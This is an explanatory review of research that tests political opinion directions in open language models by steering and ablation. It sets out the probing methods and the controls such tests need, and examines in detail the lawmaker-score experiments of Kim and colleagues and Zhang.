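# Causal validation of opinion directions by steering and ablation in language models

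## Opinion directions and the two interventions that test them

A language model produces text one piece at a time, computing long lists of internal numbers before each piece. From some of these numbers, a simple statistical model can tell whether a text leans liberal or conservative. The line along which the numbers shift as the leaning shifts is called an opinion direction. Opinion directions are fairly easy to find, but finding one doesn't show that the language model relies on it when stating an opinion. Researchers usually test this through causal validation. While the model runs, they either push the numbers along the direction (steering) or delete the part that lies along it (ablation), then measure how the answers change. This requires access to a model's internals, so most published experiments use open models, usually with 7 to 30 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).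 Most of those on political opinion concern the United States. Results may well differ for larger models and other countries' politics.

### Hidden states, layers and attention heads

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. A token's vector after a given layer is called its hidden state, or activation. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) located a partisan direction in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model with 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers.

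Each layer has two working parts. Attention heads carry information between tokens: in "The senator voted against her own bill", a head can bring information about "senator" to the position of "her". A feed-forward block then reworks each token's vector separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the whole step as an addition:

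h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ

Here h_ℓ is the hidden state after layer ℓ, Attn_ℓ the summed output of that layer's attention heads, and MLP_ℓ the output of its feed-forward block. A hidden state is therefore the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. This running total is called the residual stream. The experiments depend on this additive design, because it carries a vector that a researcher adds at layer 15 to the later layers. Some researchers work on single heads instead. *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models* (Kim, Evans and Schein, 2025) examined three models, including Llama-2-7b-chat, which has 1,024 heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers.

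### From labelled texts to a direction

A linear probe is a list of weights, one for each number in the hidden state. It multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the products:

s = w·h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …

To train a probe, a researcher needs texts with known labels, say tweets by Republican and Democratic politicians. The language model processes the texts with its own parameters frozen, the researcher records the hidden states, and a standard fitting procedure adjusts w until the scores match the labels. For two-way labels such as party the procedure is usually logistic regression. For a graded label, a lawmaker's position on a left–right scale, Kim and colleagues used ridge regression, which chooses the weights θ that minimise

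Σ (y − θ·x)² + λ‖θ‖²

where x is the activation of one attention head, y is the lawmaker's position, and λ penalises large weights so that the probe fits less noise.

Because w has as many entries as the hidden state h, it also defines a direction in the space of hidden states. Dividing w by its length gives the unit vector ŵ, and the score h·ŵ measures how far h lies along that direction. A researcher who has trained a probe on liberal and conservative text therefore already has an opinion direction.

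A simpler method, which needs no fitting, subtracts the mean hidden state of the liberal texts from that of the conservative texts (μ₁ − μ₀). As Sadeghi and Becker explain in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), this mean difference ignores how widely the texts within each class scatter. A trained probe can account for the scatter, and it often predicts better for that reason. In Tam's data, the probe reached an AUC of 0.945 and the mean difference only 0.715. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen Republican tweet scores above a randomly chosen Democratic one; guessing gives 0.5.) The geometry of that scatter also explains why better prediction does not guarantee stronger steering.

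Sparse autoencoders find directions without any labels. They learn to rebuild each hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a very large set. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, trained one with 32,768 features on the hidden states of 190,491 congressional tweets and let only 64 features be active on any one input. Researchers then read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and name it, for instance "progressive legislative advocacy". The name is an interpretation, but researchers can add or remove the feature like any other direction.

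### Why accurate prediction does not show use

A probe learns whatever separates the two sets of texts. If Republican members of Congress tweeted more about the border and Democratic members more about health care, a probe could predict party well by detecting the topic, and it would then fail on a conservative text about hospitals. Research on whether models represent truth has the same problem. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that on any usable set of true and false sentences, other properties coincide with truth, such as being easy to verify online. In earlier work, they found that the accuracy of probes fell from over 80% on a set of common facts to between 40% and 60% when negated sentences ("Paris is not the capital of France") were added.

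Researchers studying grammar made this point earlier. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word a random label. A linear probe learned these labels with 71.2% accuracy, against 97.2% for real parts of speech, so some of a probe's accuracy can come from memorising words. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, erased properties from the hidden states of BERT, an early language model. A probe could detect the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, but erasing that information left BERT's word-prediction accuracy at 94%. Erasing fine-grained parts of speech cut it to 12%.

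Kim and colleagues ran a check similar to the one with random labels. When they shuffled the lawmakers' scores, the correlation between predicted and actual scores dropped from about 0.85 for the best heads to about 0.15. This makes it unlikely that the probes were fitting noise, but it doesn't show that the models use the direction. Barez and colleagues draw the same distinction, calling a structure a feature only if it both predicts a concept and causally affects it.

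### Adding a direction and removing it

Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the hidden state:

h′ = h + αŵ

Ablation subtracts the part of the hidden state that lies along the direction:

h′ = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ

A two-dimensional example shows what steering and ablation do. Let h = (3, 1) and ŵ = (0.6, 0.8), which has length one. The score is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. Steering with α = 2 adds (1.2, 1.6) and gives (4.2, 2.6), whose score is 4.6, two more than before. Ablation subtracts 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.56, 2.08) and gives (1.44, −1.08), whose score is 0. Along the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6), all three vectors have the same score, −1.8. Both operations therefore change the hidden state only along ŵ at the layer where they are applied, but that change can affect later layers in any way.

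The sign of α determines which side the model is pushed toward, and its size determines how strong the push is. Values of α are hard to compare between papers because they are scaled differently. Kim and colleagues multiplied α by the typical spread of each head's activations and varied it from −30 to 30. Tam scaled the push to between 15% and 30% of the hidden state's length. In the example above, h has length 3.16, so α = 2 gives a push of 63% of that length. This is well above Tam's range, but it can't be compared with Kim and colleagues' range without knowing the spread of the activations.

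Steering and ablation test different claims about a direction. If steering toward the conservative side makes a model's answers more conservative, the direction is sufficient to move the opinion, but only in a weak sense. Barez and colleagues define sufficiency more strictly, as the behaviour occurring when only the component in question is active, whereas steering leaves the rest of the model running. Strong enough steering may also put the model in a state that never arises in ordinary use, so successful steering doesn't establish whether the direction shapes the model's opinions without intervention.

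Ablation addresses that gap. If removing the component along ŵ weakens or eliminates the stance, the model needed that component. An unchanged stance suggests that it did not, but other parts of the hidden state may hold the same information, as *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) found in small models. Failed steering is also ambiguous, because the push may have been too weak or the layer badly chosen.

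### What a convincing test includes

A steering experiment is persuasive if the model's expressed opinion shifts in the expected direction, shifts more as the steering gets stronger, and does so across prompts, while steering with a random vector doesn't produce the same effect. Unrelated outputs should also stay the same, and the text should remain coherent.

A dose-response curve, which plots the measured opinion against α, shows whether the response is graded. The opinion should move right for positive α and left for negative α (or the reverse, depending on the labels), and further as α grows in magnitude. A single stance reversal at one strength is much weaker evidence, because disturbing the model can produce arbitrary answers. If "agree" is the conservative answer to every questionnaire item, a vector that merely makes the model agree will look like a conservative one. Wording items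 in both directions guards against this. The checklist in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) also includes plotting the distribution of answers before and after steering, to see whether the intervention has forced one fixed label.

An average over prompts can hide prompts on which the effect is absent or reversed. Such inconsistency is a common weakness of steering. *SteerCheck* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which steering worked with some phrasings but not others, or its effect varied from model to model.

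The random-direction control is needed because almost any sufficiently large vector visibly changes the output, as *Many Are My Names* (2026) notes. In an experiment on story generation, *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) reports that a random direction shifted the measured outcome by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at two of the strengths. The directions from the probe shifted it by 18 to 34 points relative to the random one. Without the control, a reader would have attributed the whole shift to the probe. One random direction is a small sample. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) drew 20 for each of three kinds of control: vectors of equal length, vectors built from shuffled labels, and vectors that disturbed unrelated text as much as the real one did. The real directions moved behaviour by 0.124 on average on the study's scale, while all three kinds of control stayed near zero.

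Having a larger effect than random vectors may not be enough to validate an opinion direction. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compared vectors of equal size on simple word tasks. In a Llama model, the vector for the intended task had an effect of 0.82, and none of four comparison vectors exceeded 0.09. In a Qwen model, the intended vector scored 0.54 and a random vector scored 0.18, but three vectors with some other structure scored between 0.61 and 0.67. An equivalent test for opinions would steer with a direction for another attitude, or for plain negativity, and check whether the political answers shift just as far.

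Specificity also concerns an intervention's effects on non-political text. Sadeghi and Becker measure the side effect on neutral sentences as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without the intervention. This is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and it is zero when they are identical. They then compare directions at the same side effect, so that no direction looks better simply because it disturbs the model more. They caution that equal disturbance on neutral text need not mean equal disturbance on the task itself. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) sets a stricter and more practical standard, counting a vector as useful only if it raises its target score by at least 1/12 and beats matched random vectors by at least 1/24. The vector must also reduce factual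 fidelity and coherence by no more than 0.05 each, on scales of 0 to 1, and add no more than two percentage points of refusals.

A dose-response curve is useful only up to the steering strength at which the model stops writing coherent text. Kim and colleagues limited the strength to 30 in either direction because stronger steering produced incoherent or incomplete essays. Human or automated raters can still assign a political slant to such essays, but a curve that included those ratings would partly measure damage to the model's output.

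### Views a model does not state

Because many chat models answer political questions with a balanced list of arguments, researchers may treat a probe score as the model's underlying opinion. Herrmann and Levinstein offer a standard for such claims. They hold that an internal representation resembles a belief to the degree that it is accurate, coherent, uniform across subjects and in use, meaning that it helps determine what the model outputs. They suggest using interventions to check the last condition. Their argument concerns beliefs about facts, and they exclude contested claims, such as whether Keynesian economics is broadly correct, from tests of accuracy because these have no agreed answers. Nearly all political opinions are contested in this way, so evidence of use matters even more for opinions than for factual beliefs. A readout that plays no part in behaviour is weak evidence that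 the model holds the opinion.

Even a direction that affects behaviour may represent someone else's stance rather than the model's own. Kim and colleagues trained their probes on prompts that asked for a statement by a named politician, and Tam's labels are the parties of the people who wrote the tweets. To predict what Elizabeth Warren would say, a model has to represent her politics but doesn't need any of its own. Steering gives some evidence about the model's own stance, at least when the prompt asks for a first-person view and the answer shifts. But steering may only have changed which kind of speaker the model is imitating, which would produce much the same output.

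Studies differ on how much adopting a role changes a model's hidden states. Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, trained three kinds of probe for moral acceptability on uncontroversial actions, then told Llama 3.1 8B to respond as a liberal Democrat or as a conservative Republican. For actions that conservatives typically endorse, the unchanged probes gave a median probability of "acceptable" of 3% to 21% under the liberal role and 67% to 97% under the conservative one. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that prompting a model to play a historical figure such as Darwin changes what it says about topics such as the luminiferous aether but has little effect on a truth probe's scores. These findings may be compatible, because the aether is a settled question and Kozlowski and colleagues also found their probes largely stable on uncontroversial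 statements. On politically divisive questions, probe scores seem to depend heavily on the assigned role, so a researcher who wants the model's own stance needs at least to measure it without one.

That default stance also depends on the stage of training. A base model has only learned to continue text. An instruct model is the same model after further training to follow instructions and behave acceptably. For Llama 3.1, as Tam describes, Meta used several rounds of fine-tuning on example answers, selection among sampled answers, and optimisation toward preferred ones. This further training can change political answers considerably. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) placed both versions of three models on a scale built from American survey respondents. All three base models were near the political centre, while their instruct versions were close to the average strong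 Democrat. An experiment on an instruct model therefore does not show how its base version would respond to the same steering.

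## Steering a direction learned from lawmakers' voting scores

Kim and colleagues trained probes for political stance on scores derived from the voting record of the US Congress. These scores are a finer measure than party labels, which sort politicians into only two groups. They used the resulting directions to steer three open models, Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b-instruct and Vicuna-7b, while the models wrote short essays on divisive issues.

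### Scores from roll-call votes

The political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal developed the measure, called DW-NOMINATE, in the 1980s. It uses how members of Congress voted on each bill to place them on a map, where legislators with similar voting records are close together (Voteview, *About the project*). Kim and colleagues used only the map's first dimension, which runs from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

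A second dimension of the voting scores once captured disputes that cut across party lines, such as slavery, civil rights and abortion. According to Pew Research Center's *The polarization in today’s Congress has roots that go back decades* (2014, updated 2022), that dimension has mattered less since about 2000 because members now vote along liberal–conservative lines on almost every issue. A single score therefore covers taxes, guns and abortion.

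The score also separates the parties almost completely. Pew Research Center found that no Democrat has scored to the right of any Republican in the House since 2002, or in the Senate since 2004. The scores also reflect more than ideology. *Do the coordinates represent ideology?*, an explanatory page on the method, cites work by McCarty, Poole and Rosenthal showing that parties influence legislators' scores. A member who votes with the party against their own convictions would get a more partisan score than those convictions warrant.

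### What the probes read

The 552 lawmakers were everyone who served in the 116th Congress (2019–2021), plus the president. For each one, the prompt asked for a statement by that politician and opened the answer with "In 2019, [name] said that". Kim and colleagues recorded the output of every attention head just before the model began writing the statement. Each of the three models has 1,024 heads, and they trained a separate ridge probe on each head to predict the voting scores. They trained the probes on half of the lawmakers, tested them on the other half, and then swapped the halves.

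Spearman's rank correlation was the measure of success. It is 1 if the predicted and actual scores put the lawmakers in the same order and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The best attention head reached 0.854 in Llama-2, 0.846 in Mistral and 0.861 in Vicuna. Averaging the predictions of the 32 best heads raised these figures slightly. Non-linear probes, which are more flexible, did about as well as linear ones, so treating the stance as a straight line seems to lose little. With shuffled scores, a correlation of about 0.15 remained, probably because the best of 1,024 probes will always show some correlation by chance.

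Party alone could produce correlations as high as 0.85. Suppose a probe detected only party, in an evenly split Congress where every Democrat scores to the left of every Republican. If it gave all members of a party the same score, its rank correlation would be 0.87. If it ordered them at random within each party, the correlation would be 0.75. The correlations for the best single heads fall inside that range. The probes may well tell moderates from hardliners, but a correlation across the whole Congress can't show this, while correlations within each party could.

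A politician's name alone may also be nearly enough for a probe to predict their voting scores. Nourji (2026), in *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, repeated the probing on Llama-2 and got the same 0.854. When the prompt instead asked the model only to reverse the letters of the politician's name, the best head still predicted the scores at 0.771. The drop was larger in two newer models, from 0.881 to 0.682 in Llama 3.1 and from 0.833 to 0.692 in Qwen 2.5. Much of what the probes detect is therefore present as soon as the model recognises the person, whether or not it is about to write anything political.

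Kim and colleagues tested whether the models had simply memorised the voting scores. They applied the same probes, without retraining, to prompts that asked for a statement by one of 400 news outlets. They compared the probes' predictions with scores from Ad Fontes Media, a company that has at least one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning analyst rate each article. The correlations were 0.798 for Llama-2, 0.764 for Mistral and 0.720 for Vicuna. Memorised voting scores can't explain these correlations, since news outlets have none, but the models may still have associated each outlet's name with its political reputation.

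The probes also gave sensible readings on text with no names in it. When Mistral wrote a balanced essay on immigration, the score of one of its best heads moved to the liberal side during arguments in favour and to the conservative side during arguments against. These were selected examples, and Kim and colleagues left a systematic test to later work. The Llama-2 probes were much less reliable outside the United States. The correlation for 411 political parties worldwide was 0.531. It was above 0.84 for Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, but negative for some other countries.

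### From a probe to a push

For the steering itself, Kim and colleagues borrowed a method that Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, had developed to make models answer more truthfully. It changes the output x of a single attention head:

x′ = x + ασθ

Here θ is the weights the probe learned for that head, σ is the typical spread of the head's activations, and α is the steering strength. A negative α pushes toward the liberal side and a positive α toward the conservative side. Kim and colleagues applied the formula only to the K heads whose probes predicted best, for every token the model wrote.

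The factor σ allows the same α to be used for heads whose outputs vary by very different amounts. Li and colleagues scaled θ to length one, so α is measured in standard deviations. If Kim and colleagues did the same, α = 20 shifts each chosen head's output by twenty standard deviations, to a value it would almost never reach in ordinary use. They changed at most 96 of the 1,024 heads, which limits the overall change to the hidden state. Still, a shift this large tests the model's response to an exaggerated signal, which could differ from its response to ordinary variation along the direction.

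The essay prompt asked for a statement about an issue, without naming a politician, and opened the answer with "Regarding [issue], I believe that". Kim and colleagues used nine issues, seven steering strengths from −30 to 30 in steps of 10, six values of K from 16 to 96, and three models. One essay per combination makes 1,134 essays.

GPT-4o rated the political slant of every essay on a seven-point scale. To check these ratings, ten Americans (three Democrats, four independents and three Republicans) rated 21 of the essays. Their average ratings agreed closely with GPT-4o's (intraclass correlation of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement). All 21 essays came from Llama-2, so the check provides little evidence of how well GPT-4o rates the other two models' essays.

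### How far the essays moved

In all three models, essays became more conservative as α rose. The last column of the table gives the correlation between α and the rated slant when Kim and colleagues steered 64, 80 or 96 heads. They found that steering more heads worked better.

| Model | Best head, lawmakers | Best 32 heads, lawmakers | Best 32 heads, news outlets | Steering strength and essay slant |
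|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 0.854 | 0.870 | 0.798 | 0.607 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct | 0.846 | 0.864 | 0.764 | 0.396 |
| Vicuna-7b | 0.861 | 0.885 | 0.720 | 0.381 |

Each correlation in the last column is based on 189 essays, so even Vicuna's is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the squared correlations show that α accounts for only about 37% of the variation in rank for Llama-2 and about 15% for the other two models. Some of the remaining variation must come from the issues themselves, because the calculation pools nine topics on which the models start from different positions. More accurate probes also did not go with stronger steering effects, since Vicuna's probes predicted lawmakers' scores best but its essays responded least to steering.

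Llama-2's statements on immigration show the shift. Without steering, the model wrote in favor of a comprehensive and humane approach that also addressed border security. At α = −20, it wrote about systemic injustices and the struggle for immigrant rights. At α = 20, it wrote that immigration should be based on merit and freedom, not on socialism or globalism.

Steering worked most reliably on immigration and abortion and least reliably on free speech and trust in science, though the correlation was positive for every issue. Kim and colleagues suggest that people hold a wider range of positions on immigration and abortion, which would let the model's answers vary more. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

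Essays on some issues, especially gun control and climate change, were also much longer when steered toward the liberal side. Kim and colleagues wonder whether this is because liberals and conservatives argue differently, but steering toward the conservative side may also have damaged the writing more. At α = 20, Llama-2 wrote that all people should be able to marry someone of their choice regardless of gender, and in the next sentence that marriage should be between a man and a woman. A rater can fairly call that passage conservative even though it contradicts itself.

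In a separate test with steering strengths up to 50 in either direction, GPT-4o judged fewer than 40% of essays coherent at every strength beyond ±30, in all three models. At α = −50, Mistral repeated a phrase about not being able to work until it ran out of space. The cutoff of 30 excludes the worst of this damage, but the damage doesn't begin abruptly there. *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (Zhang, 2026), a master's thesis that Schein supervised, used the same kind of direction on other tasks. It had to limit steering to ±20 in a simulated vote because ±30 often produced unreadable answers.

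Kim and colleagues also tested whether steering works on events after September 2022, when Llama-2's training data ended. They gave the model neutral facts about the 2023 autoworkers' strike and the ADVANCE Act, an American nuclear energy law signed in 2024, and asked for a political opinion, an essay or a statement. The correlations between α and slant were 0.470 for the strike and 0.479 for the law. Each comes from only 21 essays, so the true value could plausibly lie anywhere between about 0.05 and 0.75. The results make it unlikely that steering merely brings up stored opinions on familiar topics.

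A dose-response curve for slant mixes changes of position with changes of argument and vocabulary, and the ratings alone can't separate them. Llama-2 supported the nuclear law at both α = −20 and α = 20, but for different reasons. Under the liberal push it praised the law for helping marginalised communities and the climate, and under the conservative push for reducing dependence on Russia and China. On the strike, the conservative push did produce outright opposition, in a single sentence.

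### Late heads that read but do not steer

In Llama-2, the heads that predict ideology fall into two groups, one in layers 1 to 21 and the other in layers 22 to 32. Kim and colleagues steered each group separately. Steering the earlier layers changed the essays' slant, which had a correlation of 0.540 with the steering strength α, while steering the later layers had no measurable effect (−0.022). For example, when given a conservative push of α = 20 in the earlier layers, the model wrote that marriage should only be between a man and a woman. With the same push in the later layers, it defended everyone's right to marry the person they love, much as it did without steering.

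Poor prediction does not explain the failure. One head in layer 26 predicts the lawmakers' scores at 0.840, the seventh-best result among the model's 1,024 heads and only 0.014 below the best. The main experiment chose heads by how well they predict, so it steered this head in every steered run, apparently with little effect. Directions trained on the same labels in the same way within one model can therefore predict almost equally well but differ in whether steering along them changes the text.

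This may also help explain the differences between models. Only one of Llama-2's ten most predictive heads is in layers 22 to 32, compared with two of Mistral's and five of Vicuna's. Steering has the largest effect in Llama-2, followed by Mistral and then Vicuna. Three models are far too few to establish a connection, but if late heads are equally inert in Vicuna, choosing heads by probe accuracy would have meant steering many heads that have no effect.

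Two details of the layer test are unclear. The text describes it as an analysis of Llama-2, but the figure caption names all three models. The caption also gives K as 96, but Kim and colleagues do not explain whether they took 96 heads from each group or divided the overall best 96 between the two. If they divided them, the later group was probably smaller, which would weaken the steering. The difference between 0.540 and zero looks too large for unequal group sizes to explain fully, but repeating the test with equal numbers of heads would settle it. Even then, failure to steer at the later layers would not prove that the model ignores the information there. A change made that late has few layers left in which to affect the output, and the model might use the information in a way that adding a constant vector does not imitate.

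### What the missing controls leave open

Kim and colleagues report no steering with random directions. They used shuffled scores only to test the probe, so their results don't show how much steering with the same strength in an arbitrary direction would change the essays. They could have run this control with little extra work by steering with the weights of the probes trained on shuffled scores.

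Disturbance to the model is still unlikely to explain the whole effect. If it did, pushes to either side should change the slant in a similar way, and the ratings would not climb steadily from −30 to 30. The late-layer result also supports this, because pushes of the same kind left the slant unchanged there. However, the study lacks a baseline of random directions for judging the size of the effect. Any fixed direction might tilt the text a little to one side, and only a set of random ones would show how large a correlation can arise that way. This comparison matters more for the correlation of 0.38 than for the one of 0.61.

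Li and colleagues did run the random-direction control in their work on truthfulness. On a combined score for truthful and informative answers, the original LLaMA-7B got 30.5%. Steering along a random direction gave 31.2%, and steering along the probe's direction gave 34.8%. This is some reassurance about the method, though for a different model and property. The random direction also changed next-token predictions on ordinary text less (a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.02, against 0.06 for the probe's direction), even though its steering strength α was higher (20 against 15). Matching α therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) describes a closer match, in which the random push is the same size as the real one at every token position.

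Comparing the learned direction with random ones would not rule out that it represents something other than ideology as a whole. It might push the model toward religious language or national security themes, either of which could make essays look more conservative. This is hard to exclude because the voting scores combine many issues. Hu, Yang and colleagues warn in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* that describing political opinions on a single axis can confound different concepts. Steering with directions for religiosity or assertiveness would test whether those concepts produce the same shift.

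### Whose view the essays express

Zhang acknowledges that a direction learned from prompts about named politicians probably mixes ideology with party affiliation and with recognition of those politicians. Kim and colleagues accordingly write about perspectives that a model reflects or simulates, and do not claim that it believes anything.

The experiment supports the conclusion that the model uses some shared representation of political perspective for lawmakers, news outlets and unsigned essays, and that pushing along it changes what the model writes. The steering prompt asks for a first-person view, but that doesn't bring the experiment closer to the model's own opinion. Any speaker could open with "I believe that", and a push to the right may simply have the same effect as naming a conservative senator in the prompt.

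One comparison within the study is a reason for caution about treating the probe's score as a model's opinion. Kim and colleagues had each model write 90 essays on the same nine issues without steering and averaged the probe scores over the text. The averages were all slightly conservative, at 0.054 for Llama-2, 0.048 for Vicuna and 0.143 for Mistral. Yet in the steering experiment, GPT-4o rated the unsteered essays of all three models as leaning liberal. The prompts differed, since the first set mostly asked for overviews of a debate and the second asked for a belief, and zero on the probe's scale need not mean political neutrality. Even so, using the average score as a measure of opinion would wrongly predict the political lean of the essays all three models write when asked what they believe.

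These experiments also don't explain why the unsteered essays lean liberal. Kim and colleagues report no ablation, so their work doesn't show whether the lean depends on the direction they found. Removing the component along θ from the same heads, at α = 0, would test this directly.

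## Whether the same direction works across tasks, wordings and languages

If a model relies on one representation of political stance, steering along it should affect not only the essays the model writes but also how it judges other people's statements, how it votes in a simulated election and what it answers in other languages. In a 2025 conference paper that preceded the master's thesis, Zhang tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama-2 7B, Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen-2.5 7B on three new tasks: judging bias, voting and rewriting. The directions came from lawmakers' voting scores, as in the essay experiment by Kim and colleagues.

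### Judging the slant of statements

For the first task, Zhang had GPT-4o mini write 240 one-sentence statements in the names of House members, 40 on each of six issues. Three were domestic (abortion, the border wall and which bathrooms transgender people may use) and three concerned foreign aid (military support for Ukraine, military support for Israel and humanitarian relief for Gaza). Zhang then had the steered model classify each statement as leaning liberal or conservative. Zhang used seven steering strengths from −30 (liberal) to 30 (conservative) and steered between 8 and 96 of the most predictive attention heads.

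In Llama-2, the labels moved in the opposite direction to the steering. With 32 heads steered, the model called most statements conservative when steered left (α = −30) and the great majority of the same statements liberal when steered right (α = 30). Zhang had expected this contrast because, if steering moves the model's own position to the left, a given statement lies further to its right than before.

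The table gives the correlation between α and the average label. The correlation is positive when labels moved in the steered direction and negative when they moved in the opposite direction, as in Llama-2.

| Model | 8 heads | 16 heads | 32 heads | 64 heads | 96 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | −0.98 | −0.99 | −0.97 | −0.72 | −0.85 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.43 | −0.55 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
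| Qwen-2.5 7B | −0.67 | 0.35 | −0.99 | −0.91 | −0.81 |

This reading of the signs follows Zhang's text and caption, which conflict with the stated coding of the labels (+2 for liberal, −2 for conservative). Under that coding, the correlation between α and Llama-2's labels would be positive. The calculation probably used the opposite coding. The thesis repeats both the coding and the table, so it doesn't resolve the conflict, but the models' results differ under either coding.

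Llama-2's correlations are all negative. Llama-3.1's are positive except with 32 heads, and Qwen's are negative except with 16. Each larger set of heads contains the smaller ones, so Qwen's correlation changed from negative to positive when Zhang added eight heads to the first eight, and back to negative when Zhang added another sixteen.

Zhang calculated each correlation from the average labels at seven steering strengths. It measures how closely those seven averages follow a straight line, not the size of the effect. If the average label rose in equal steps from −0.03 to 0.03, the correlation would be 1 even though hardly any labels had changed, and a rise from −1.5 to 1.5 in equal steps would give the same value. A large effect can also produce a correlation near zero, for instance if steering in either direction makes the model answer "liberal".

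Each correlation is also computed from only seven points, so by the usual 5% standard, any value between about −0.75 and 0.75 is compatible with no linear trend. Both correlations that reverse sign within a model, −0.55 in Llama-3.1 and 0.35 in Qwen, fall in that range, so these reversals may be irregularities in a weak or curved response. The difference between Llama-2 and Llama-3.1 is much harder to dismiss, because when Zhang steered eight heads in each, the correlation was −0.98 in Llama-2 and 0.88 in Llama-3.1.

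Zhang suggests that Llama-3.1 treats ideology and perceived bias as the same dimension, so steering the model to the left makes the label "liberal" more likely. This would explain the positive correlations but not the negative one at 32 heads, the number of heads reported in the thesis for its text experiments.

Some heads may also steer backwards, so that adding a concept's direction reduces the concept in the output. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) identifies 15 combinations of model and concept in which this happens, even though the direction separates examples well and points toward the concept. Reversing the sign for selected heads improved steering by up to 138% in the same steering method that Zhang used. If some of a model's best ideology heads behave this way, the net effect depends on the mix of heads, and steering more of them could reverse it. Steering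 Zhang's heads one at a time would show whether this happened.

The Llama-2 result could occur without a change of viewpoint. American conservatives often use "liberal" as a criticism, so steering the model toward conservative speech could make that word a more likely label whatever the statement says. Zhang could have checked this by asking the model to label sentences with no political content. Zhang also does not report a comparison with random directions, which would show how easily steering of this strength makes one label dominate, whatever the direction.

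### Simulated votes

In the second task, the models chose between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Zhang wrote 40 prompts set in the politics of 2019 and gave the models either a liberal or a conservative persona. Zhang steered 16, 32 or 64 attention heads at strengths up to 20 in either direction.

With the liberal persona, all three models chose Biden almost every time at every steering strength. With the conservative persona, Llama-3.1 shifted as expected, toward Trump when Zhang steered it right and toward Biden when Zhang steered it left. Llama-2 shifted the wrong way, choosing Biden more often when steered right, and Qwen hardly shifted. In the thesis, Zhang describes the same experiment more cautiously, reporting a weak rightward shift in both Llama-3.1 and Qwen that varied with the number of heads, and no clear trend in Llama-2 apart from the paradoxical increase in Biden votes.

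A ceiling effect explains part of the liberal persona's stability. A model that already votes for Biden on nearly every prompt can't move much further left. It could still move right, but the average vote may be too coarse to show this. If the model always gives its most likely answer, a fall in Biden's probability from 99% to 60% leaves the vote unchanged. Comparing the probabilities of the two names at each steering strength would reveal such a shift.

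The persona may also limit the effect of steering. In the thesis, Zhang suggests that an instruction to answer as a liberal already moves the hidden state so far along the direction that a further push adds little. Similarly, in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), steering personality traits changed a model's answers to forced-choice questions but had no observable effect once the prompt described an extroverted character. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports more generally that steering along one direction can have very different effects at different points in a conversation.

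A simpler reason the persona would dominate is that one of Zhang's prompts asks who a liberal (or a conservative) would most likely vote for, which is close to a factual question. A model whose own stance had moved to the right should still answer that a liberal would vote for Biden. Steering with a direction that changes the model's stance without damaging its knowledge of politics should therefore have little effect on prompts like this. Prompts without a persona would better test whether the direction affects voting.

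Zhang also suggests that safety training may have taught the models to prefer socially acceptable answers, so steering them strongly toward conservative views could trigger a learned correction and produce a vote for Biden. This would fit Llama-2's reversal, but Llama-3.1 was also trained on human preferences and moved in the expected direction. Zhang tested no base models, so the experiment can't separate the effect of this training from other differences between the models.

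Zhang's remaining explanation is that the models represent voting separately from ideological language, perhaps drawing on social identity or on opinions about the two candidates. This would explain a weak response to steering, as in Qwen, but not by itself a reversed response. Training a probe on vote choices and steering along its direction would test the idea directly. If that direction changed votes where the lawmaker direction did not, it would greatly strengthen the case for separate representations.

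### Rewriting statements to be neutral

Zhang tested the third task only on Llama-2, with 32 heads and steering strengths of −30, 0 and 30. The model had to rewrite the 240 statements in politically neutral language, and GPT-5 then sorted the rewrites into five categories from left to right. The rewrites shifted to the left at −30 and to the right at 30. Zhang shows the proportions in a chart but does not give the numbers.

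One of the statements concerned privacy and safety for transgender students. Without steering, Llama-2 wrote of a balance between privacy and inclusion. At α = −30, it also wrote of a struggle for justice against "systemic oppression". At α = 30, it stressed the actions and preferences of individuals, then became incoherent. Zhang reports that steering to the right often damaged fluency, while steering to the left produced coherent progressive text. The paper includes no coherence scores, so it is unclear how many rewrites were affected, but GPT-5 must have rated some damaged text at α = 30.

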